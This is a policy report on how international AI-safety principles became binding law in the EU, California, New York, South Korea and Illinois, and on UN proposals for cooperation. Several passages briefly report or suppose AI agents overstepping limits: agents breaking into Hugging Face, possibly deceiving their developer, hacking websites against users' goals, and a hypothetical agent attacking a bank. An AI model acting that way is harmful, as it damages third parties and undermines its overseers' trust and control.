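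## Where have the principles become binding law?

Governments have imposed stricter binding rules on companies that build civilian AI than on armies. The clearest example is the requirement that frontier developers publish how they will manage severe risks. Governments only asked for this at Bletchley Park, but less than two years later California made it law, with a fine for companies that break it.

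### From a request to a fine

In the text the UK government published after Bletchley, governments "encourage" developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". A developer that trained a powerful model and published nothing could say in its defense that the governments set no date, described no document and did not define which capabilities count as harmful.

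In May 2024 the companies that signed the Seoul Commitments turned the request into a promise to produce a safety framework with specified contents by the Paris summit of February 2025. AGORA's copy of the text also includes the condition that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". If Halden had signed and missed the deadline, a watchdog could have given it an F, but no authority could have fined it or demanded the document.

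The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning dangers that could spread widely through the EU, to assess and reduce those risks. The law presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. A company that signs the Code must finish its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. Within five business days of finishing the framework, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also review the framework at least once a year and record any failure to follow it.

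Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Code. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's obligations.

The EU asks companies to publish less than they had promised in Seoul. Signatories of the Code need to publish only a summary of their framework, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public may therefore see very little of the framework that the regulator receives in full. Mistral signed the Code but still had no public framework in June 2026, so it could be meeting its European obligations but not its Seoul commitment.

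California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish the framework itself, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They may remove trade secrets and security details, but they have to describe what they cut and why. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

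SB 53 also has the most exact definitions of the four texts. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and a large developer as one that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evades control. The definition excludes discrimination against women by hiring software, however many applicants it affects.

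| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Commitments | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should act | "All relevant actors" | 16 companies, later 20 | Providers of the most advanced models that sign | Developers above the computing and revenue limits |
| What the public gets | Openness about plans | The framework, minus sensitive details | A summary, if necessary | The framework, with explained cuts |
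| Deadline | None | February 2025 | Two weeks before a model's release | 1 January 2026; changes within 30 days |
| Who enforces it | Nobody | Nobody | The Commission, under the AI Act | The state Attorney General |
| Largest fine | None | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the Act | $1 million per violation |
| Earlier text credited | Other international efforts, in general | None | The AI Act | Companies' own practice and a state report |

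Under SB 53 a large developer has to "comply with" its own framework, so whatever it writes there becomes a legal duty. If Halden's framework promises an outside biology test before every release and Halden skips one, the Attorney General can sue. But Halden can also choose to promise less. California requires a company to describe its thresholds but doesn't set any. SB 53 also leaves out the Seoul promise not to release a model whose risks stay above the threshold. The EU Code largely keeps that promise, since signatories agree to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. A company in California that drops such a promise from its framework only has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

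### What a breach would cost

The two fines differ greatly in size. Suppose Halden has a yearly turnover of €10 billion and would gain €20 million by skipping the biology test to launch two weeks early. California can fine it at most $1 million for the violation, so skipping the test pays even if Halden is certain to be caught. The Commission could fine it up to €300 million for failing to assess its risks properly, so skipping would lose money on average once the chance of that fine passed about 7%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real deterrent is weaker. But the Commission can also demand access to a model or order its recall, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and a recall could cost a company more than a fine.

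The rules on reporting incidents differ too. Under the Code, a company has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California also defines incidents narrowly, so a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone.

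OpenAI may therefore not have had to report its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to California, unless the agents had also deceived the company in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The break-in looks like a reportable breach under the Code, provided the models involved fell under the Act. Even if OpenAI had reported it to California, residents would not have seen the report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the state's emergency office will publish annual anonymised totals.

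SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who assess or manage these risks for telling the Attorney General or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The Seoul signatories made no such promise. This protection may matter more in practice than the fine, since outsiders have few other ways to learn that a company skipped a test.

### Who the drafters credited

None of the three later texts mentions the Bletchley Declaration. The omission means little for the Seoul Commitments, because the British and South Korean governments announced them at the summit that followed Bletchley. But METR notes that the practice of publishing such policies predates both summits.

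The stated legal basis for the Code's framework is two articles and three recitals of the AI Act, but the summits' influence shows in the Code's requirements and in who drafted them. Signatories must explain how outsiders, including governments, influence their decisions to develop or release a model, a requirement that closely resembles a Seoul commitment. When they list possible risks, they must take account of information from initiatives such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, if the AI Office has endorsed those initiatives for the purpose. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups that wrote the chapter, and one of its vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, had been a lead writer of the first International AI Safety Report.

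California's legislators credited a state working group of experts and the companies themselves. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they wrote that major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. The Seoul summit probably helped to establish that practice, since most of the published frameworks came out after it. SB 53 and the Seoul Commitments both refer to "unreleased model weights", but this is weak evidence of Seoul's influence because the White House pledges of July 2023 used the phrase first.

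The European and Californian duties overlap so much that one document can satisfy both. METR (2025) published a sample framework that marks which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. No government negotiated this overlap, and it is one of the better examples of interoperable rules so far.

### The rest of the EU's AI Act

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. Every provider must keep technical documentation, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The duties on severe risks apply to far fewer companies, and the Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to a "small number" of them.

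Fines for breaking these rules can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Google or Microsoft, 3% would be several billion euros.

The EU has delayed its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The rules cover human oversight, record-keeping and data quality. They were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved them to 2 December 2027, a 16-month delay that Tanner and colleagues describe. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

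When Britain limited the Bletchley summit to frontier AI, it left everyday harms to national governments and existing bodies. The EU's rules on frontier AI are now in force, but many of its rules on everyday harms are not.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first AI treaty meant to bind governments. It opened for signature in September 2024 and had 21 signatories as of October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

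The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the missing ratifications would most likely come from the 15 other European signatories, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If four of them had ratified on 15 January 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

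The convention will also do less about companies than about governments. Parties must apply its principles to public authorities, but for private companies they can take "other appropriate measures" instead. Norway declared that it would apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, so companies there will face few new duties. China and India, which signed the Bletchley Declaration, have not signed the convention. The United States signed it under Biden, but the Trump administration "totally" rejects global governance of AI and is unlikely to ask the Senate to ratify it.

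### South Korea, New York and Illinois

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers both frontier models and everyday systems. Developers of the largest models have to manage risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the science ministry. Companies also have to tell people when they are using generative AI, and large foreign providers have to appoint a representative in the country. The government has not yet started imposing fines, and the largest will be 30 million won (about $20,000), which does little to deter a company the size of Google.

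New York's RAISE Act is much closer to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million.

Illinois has written the older principles on fairness and transparency into a law that does not mention catastrophic risk. Under a 2024 amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers or applicants. They must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. A rejected applicant in Illinois therefore has a right that an applicant in France will not have until the EU's high-risk rules begin.

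The state laws are vulnerable to federal action. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Did the declarations prepare the ground?

One explanation for these laws is that legislators built on the earlier declarations. Cole (2024), a legal scholar, describes the OECD's 2019 principles as a first step towards regulation and an influential reference point. The best evidence is in the definitions. SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that infers from its input, for "explicit or implicit objectives", how to produce outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". Both phrases are in the OECD's definition of AI, and the EU and the Council of Europe also wrote theirs to match it. A company operating in all these places can at least be sure they regulate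 the same thing.

The other explanation is that legislators acted for domestic reasons and would have done so anyway. The dates support this. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and EU governments had agreed their own version by December 2022, 11 months before Bletchley. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* compares that version with the other drafts. The Commission's proposal already included a ban on some kinds of social scoring, months before UNESCO members adopted a text against it.

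It is harder to tell whether the summit influenced the rules on powerful general-purpose models, because negotiators settled them in December 2023, a month after it took place. But that November, France, Germany and Italy, all signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for such models. The summit may have made negotiators more worried about catastrophe, but it also gave those three governments a voluntary alternative to cite.

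The history of California's law is also mostly domestic. Senator Scott Wiener introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It would have required written safety protocols and imposed stricter mandates. Newsom vetoed it that September, and the working group's report followed on 17 June 2025, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to include the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The California Legislature (2025) lists three sponsors, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, all American advocacy groups. In his signing statement, Newsom cited the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The 10^26 threshold also has an American source, Biden's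 executive order.

The domestic explanation better accounts for why these laws exist, but the declarations help explain what is in them. Newsom vetoed a bill that went well beyond what companies had promised and signed one that mostly made their promises compulsory. The Seoul Commitments had extended those promises from a few companies to much of the industry, which made them easier to write into law. Without Seoul, California could still have copied the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it would have had more trouble calling them standard practice.

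SB 53 requires little change from companies that already followed their own frameworks, apart from reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. It matters more for companies that published their frameworks late, published little or might have stopped publishing. The Bletchley Declaration contributed least, because its one sentence on the subject was too vague to copy.

### Which principles are now duties

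Of the six principles that run through the international texts, legislators have turned two into clear duties and two into partial ones.

| Principle | Binding duties in force | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Risk assessment for the largest models in the EU and South Korea; published frameworks in California | A legal limit on how dangerous a model may be |
| Transparency | Frameworks, model reports and training-data summaries; notice to people dealing with AI | In the EU, public access to full frameworks |
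| Accountability | Fines, incident reports and whistleblower protection | An easy way for victims to claim compensation |
| Human rights | EU bans on practices such as social scoring; the Illinois rules on hiring | The EU's high-risk rules and the Council of Europe convention |
| Interoperability | None | Any duty to accept another country's tests |
| Cooperation | None between governments worldwide | Any duty to share test results, warnings or computing power |

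Accountability is only partial because companies owe these duties to regulators. Only California's Attorney General can seek a fine under SB 53, and the European Commission dropped its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Someone harmed by a model therefore has to rely on ordinary law, which may require them to show exactly what went wrong inside a system the company controls.

Interoperability and cooperation are different because they are mainly promises between governments. California can require a company to publish a document, but it can't force Japan to accept the company's test results. Only a treaty could do that, and the Council of Europe's treaty, which includes provisions on cooperation, was four ratifications short of entering into force in October 2026. National legislators also have little reason to write these promises into their own laws. Domestic AI safety laws protect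 their voters, but sharing computing power with Kenya or test results with Brazil costs money and mostly helps people who can't vote for them.

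## What could the second UN Dialogue agree?

Governments' next chance to settle questions of cooperation and interoperability at the UN is the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The president of the General Assembly appointed two UN ambassadors as co-chairs, Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue*. South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers, while Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people, can only use AI that others build.

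### Common understandings by September 2027

The first Co-Chairs only had to write a summary. Cha and Williams must also hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, as Joris de Mooij explains in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Those understandings will go to the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

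López and Tammsaar could record disagreement, and wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. Cha and Williams can't present a disagreement as a common understanding. They have about six and a half months between their appointment and the meeting. Speeches will fill most of the meeting's two days, so governments will have to do nearly all the bargaining beforehand.

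The Assembly did not specify how detailed the understandings should be, and their value will largely depend on that. Governments could agree that AI incidents are a priority, which would commit them to nothing. They could instead agree that a government should warn another within 72 hours of learning that an AI system built on its territory has broken into the other's computers, and outsiders could tell whether a government had done so.

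Governments could also use the review to decide whether to renew, change or close the Dialogue and the Panel. The Assembly created both by resolution and can do any of these by passing another. Closing them looks unlikely, since only two countries voted against appointing the Panel's members. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, so closing the Panel in September 2027 would end their terms little more than halfway through.

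A more realistic danger is that governments keep both bodies but give them no money. Governments could also use the review to give the Dialogue new work, such as collecting reports of AI incidents. De Mooij expects the common understandings to set a precedent for what the Dialogue becomes.

### A divided vote in November

On 24 November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on supporting the Panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. The Assembly's resolution creating the two bodies had passed without a vote. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the Russian draft, according to 72news.ru.

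Reports differ on the number of abstentions and the date. Russian accounts give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 and cites the UN's press release. The higher figure is more likely to be right because it brings the total to 183 countries, the number that voted on a text about sand and dust storms in the same batch of resolutions. EconoTimes also dates the vote to 25 November. But the Russian legal news agency RAPSI published the result at 10:37 Moscow time that morning, when it was the middle of the night in New York, so the committee must have voted on the 24th.

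In the draft's 13 paragraphs, the sponsors affirm the UN's central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI. They call for technology transfer, stronger digital sovereignty and the protection of cultural and linguistic diversity. They also want to prevent a few companies and states from monopolising AI, CNews reports, and to ensure respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. The draft excludes military uses, as does the Dialogue.

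Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, blamed the Western votes on opposition to sharing technology and to helping developing countries. The objections that EconoTimes reports were different:

- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It probably meant open-source AI, because RAPSI reports that some governments had complained during the talks of too much attention to it.
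- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the sponsors had departed from an earlier commitment and were trying to influence a separate UN digital process before governments had discussed its substance. That process is probably the review of the Compact.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.
- Britain said the vote itself showed a lack of consensus.

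The EU has a reasonable point about procedure. If the Assembly lists its priorities in December, Cha and Williams will start consulting governments about priorities that a majority has already chosen. But some countries may also be objecting to the procedure because they dislike the passages on technology transfer and monopolies and would rather not say so.

The 57 opponents disagree with one another about the Panel and the Dialogue. In February, America's European allies voted to appoint the Panel, which the United States opposed. In November, they joined the United States in rejecting a text that supports the same Panel. The EU wanted to protect the Dialogue's timetable, while the American government objects to the Dialogue itself.

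The Co-Chairs may learn most from Zambia's abstention. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. As China's partner in a coalition on AI capacity-building, it might have been expected to vote for the draft. Mexico voted in favour but asked other governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue.

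The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. The committee and the Assembly have the same members, and abstentions don't count, so the draft should pass if governments vote the same way again. Votes from about two in five UN members would be enough to pass the resolution, but Cha and Williams need agreement from both sides, including the governments of nearly all the countries outside China where companies develop frontier models.

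### The call from Bridgetown

The day before the committee voted, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, told the journalist Goldberg that the idea for the summit came from growing concern about AI models hacking into websites and acting against their users' goals. He also wanted to broaden a debate that usually concerns a few laboratories in the United States and China.

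The organisers planned no negotiated outcome. They expected government ministers, AI companies, members of the Panel, a senior US diplomat and experts from China to attend, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). At the close, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called on governments to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. Guterres wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do these things alone, according to a report by the UN's news service carried by allAfrica (2026).

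Guterres wants the framework finished within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation.

The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes it as a political appeal by the hosts, with no firm funding promises and no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. It is therefore closer to a chair's summary than to a declaration like Bletchley's.

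Two other appeals had more signatories. The leaders of Finland and Norway issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September, and by the eve of the summit 32 states and the European Commission had signed it. Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded that call (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*). President Emmanuel Macron told the summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security.

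Governments that want to turn any of this into an agreed text have several meetings in 2027:

- 3–4 May: the second Dialogue, in New York
- 21–22 June: the next AI summit, in Geneva
- September: the review of the Global Digital Compact
- November: Guterres's target date for the framework
- December: the G20 summit, which Britain will host in Manchester

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework. Governments will have their best opportunity to give the UN a role in running the framework at the review, about two months before Guterres's target date.

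### Five proposals

Guterres and others have proposed five main ideas that the Co-Chairs could try to turn into common understandings. The last column of the table is a judgement based on governments' votes and statements.

| Proposal | Who wants it | What someone would have to monitor | Who would probably block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Guterres, campaigners and some researchers | What models can do, and how governments use them | The United States, and governments that use mass surveillance |
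| Shared incident reports | Guterres and Gill | Whether companies tell their governments, and whether governments warn others | The United States and China, if reporting were compulsory |
| Child protection | Guterres and children's rights groups | Whether outsiders tested a product before children used it | Few would oppose the aim; the United States might oppose compulsory testing |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Guterres and Gill, in a weaker form | The quality of each country's laboratories | The United States and China, which distrust each other's results |
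| Funding for capacity-building | Guterres and developing countries | Whether donors pay, and who gets the benefit | Rich governments, by not paying |

### Red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns that it will become increasingly difficult for people to meaningfully control AI in the coming years. It calls on governments to agree on prohibitions before that happens, and Guterres supports the idea.

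Some red lines would apply to governments. A ban on mass biometric surveillance, for example, would restrict the police and security services, which also hold the evidence of whether they comply. A government that monitors its whole population has a strong incentive to oppose such a ban, or to accept it and deny that its own system counts as mass surveillance.

Other red lines would apply to models, and these are easier to support but difficult to check. Suppose governments agree that no company may release a model that gives useful help with making a known pathogen. A laboratory sends the model 1,000 such requests and gets no useful answer. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true failure rate after a run of tests with no failures could still be as high as three divided by the number of tests, which here is 0.3%. If people send the model 10,000 such requests in a year, up to 30 could succeed.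 The laboratory would need 30,000 tests without a failure to bring that number down to one.

No amount of testing can therefore prove that a model never crosses the line. Governments would have to agree on a tolerable failure rate, a task that ministers in Seoul left unfinished. Inspectors would also need access to the models, which neither the United States nor China has offered.

The Co-Chairs could propose something more modest, a list of AI uses that each government would ban under its own law. The EU already bans some kinds of social scoring. A list without inspections would be weak, but campaigners could hold their own governments to it.

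### Incident reports

Gill told Goldberg that he wants countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. This would revive an idea from the UN's advisory body that the Assembly left out when it set up the Dialogue.

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a bank in Barbados during a test. The company reports it to an American agency, which warns the Barbadian authorities and tells them how the agent got in. The bank fixes the weakness, and the UN circulates an account without the bank's name so that banks in other countries can check for the same problem. Under the arrangement that the United States and China announced in September, only China would be sure of a warning.

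Unlike most of the five promises, this kind tends to be one whose breaches come to light. If Barbados discovers the intrusion on its own and later learns that American officials had known for a month, those officials will have to explain why they didn't share the information. Near misses have no victim to complain, so companies have to be willing to report them. Aviation regulators have dealt with the same problem by being more lenient with pilots who report their own honest mistakes.

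Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Most low-income countries must therefore have none, so a scheme that covered them would need to pay for teams to act on warnings, as well as for reports.

The American government would probably refuse a compulsory scheme, but a voluntary one would be harder to reject because Washington has already accepted the principle in its arrangement with China. California, New York and the EU also require companies to report some incidents, so officials already receive part of the information. Of the five proposals, this one has the best chance of changing what governments do.

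### Children

When Guterres proposed his AI Child Safety Pledge in Geneva, he also supported calls for independent safety tests before AI systems reach children. "No child should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI," he said, according to *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit*, by the children's rights group 5Rights. 5Rights helped run a survey in which most children said AI should never be designed to manipulate people.

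Guterres compared AI with medicines and toys, which have to be safe before children get them. A regulator can keep an untested medicine out of the shops, but signing a pledge gives a government no new power over a chatbot.

Governments would also have to decide which products count. A company that sells a talking bear with a chatbot inside can hire a laboratory to hold a few hundred conversations with it, speaking as a six-year-old would. The same model may also run a general assistant whose terms exclude children, but a 12-year-old can sign up with a false date of birth. A rule for products aimed at children would cover the bear but miss the assistant, which far more children are likely to use. Extending the rule to every product children are likely to use would cover most of the industry, and companies would fight it.

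Governments will probably agree in New York that child protection is a priority, since no minister wants to be seen opposing it. The wording on which products need testing, and who tests them, will show whether they have agreed on anything more.

### Tests that other countries accept

Guterres said in Geneva, "When countries align on how to test systems, safety travels with the technology" (United Nations). In Bridgetown he asked for comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Neither request amounts to mutual recognition, which would require each country to accept the other's results instead of running its own tests.

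Language is one reason to be cautious about going that far. In a brief on capacity-building published on the eve of the Bridgetown summit, the Panel highlighted the value of countries testing AI in their own languages. Models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Suppose a laboratory in Norland tests a model in English and finds that it gives dangerous help in eight cases out of 1,000. In Sudland, where most people speak a creole, the same model might do so in 60 cases out of 1,000. If Sudland had agreed to accept Norland's result, its citizens would be using a model that nobody had tested in their language.

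Sudland would do better to accept Norland's result for English and run only the creole test itself. That would save most of the cost and give Norland information about the model that its own testers lack. But Sudland needs a laboratory to do this, so the proposal depends on money for capacity-building.

The United States and China are the most likely to refuse recognition. American officials have already used their testing centre to publish unflattering results about a Chinese company's models, and China would have little reason to accept its findings. But neither country could easily object to common definitions, such as what counts as a failure, and governments could realistically agree in May to work on them.

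### Money for capacity-building

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building and is seeking initial pledges of about $3 billion. He asked for the same sum in New Delhi in February, and nine months later the Bridgetown declaration still named no donors. The UN has a network of 27 training and research centres in five regions, which could spend some of the money. Participants in Bridgetown also suggested that countries in a region share a pool of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models.

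If $3 billion were divided equally among the 118 countries that had joined none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN, each would get about $25 million. That could pay for a testing team, an incident response team and a share of a regional GPU pool, but not a frontier model.

Rich governments can block a fund without voting against it by supporting the idea and then not paying. The Co-Chairs could make this visible by publishing what each donor has promised and what it has paid. They could also start with Zambia's complaint, since bringing two officials from each of the 44 or so least developed countries to New York would cost well under $1 million. Without that money, some of the governments most affected will be absent when the others discuss what those governments need.

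### Conditions that buyers can set

Some leaders in Bridgetown proposed measures that need no agreement among 193 countries. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling in a market. Mottley would make sales conditional on a "kill switch" that lets a government cut off its country's access to a model in an emergency. She also thinks an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank.

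The EU could impose Macron's condition by itself, since few companies would give up a market of about 450 million people. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company that disliked Mottley's terms could leave. Caribbean governments might do better by buying together. But a kill switch would only stop people in Barbados from using a model, and wouldn't stop an AI agent from attacking a Barbadian bank from a server abroad. Barbados would still depend on a warning from the country where the agent was built.
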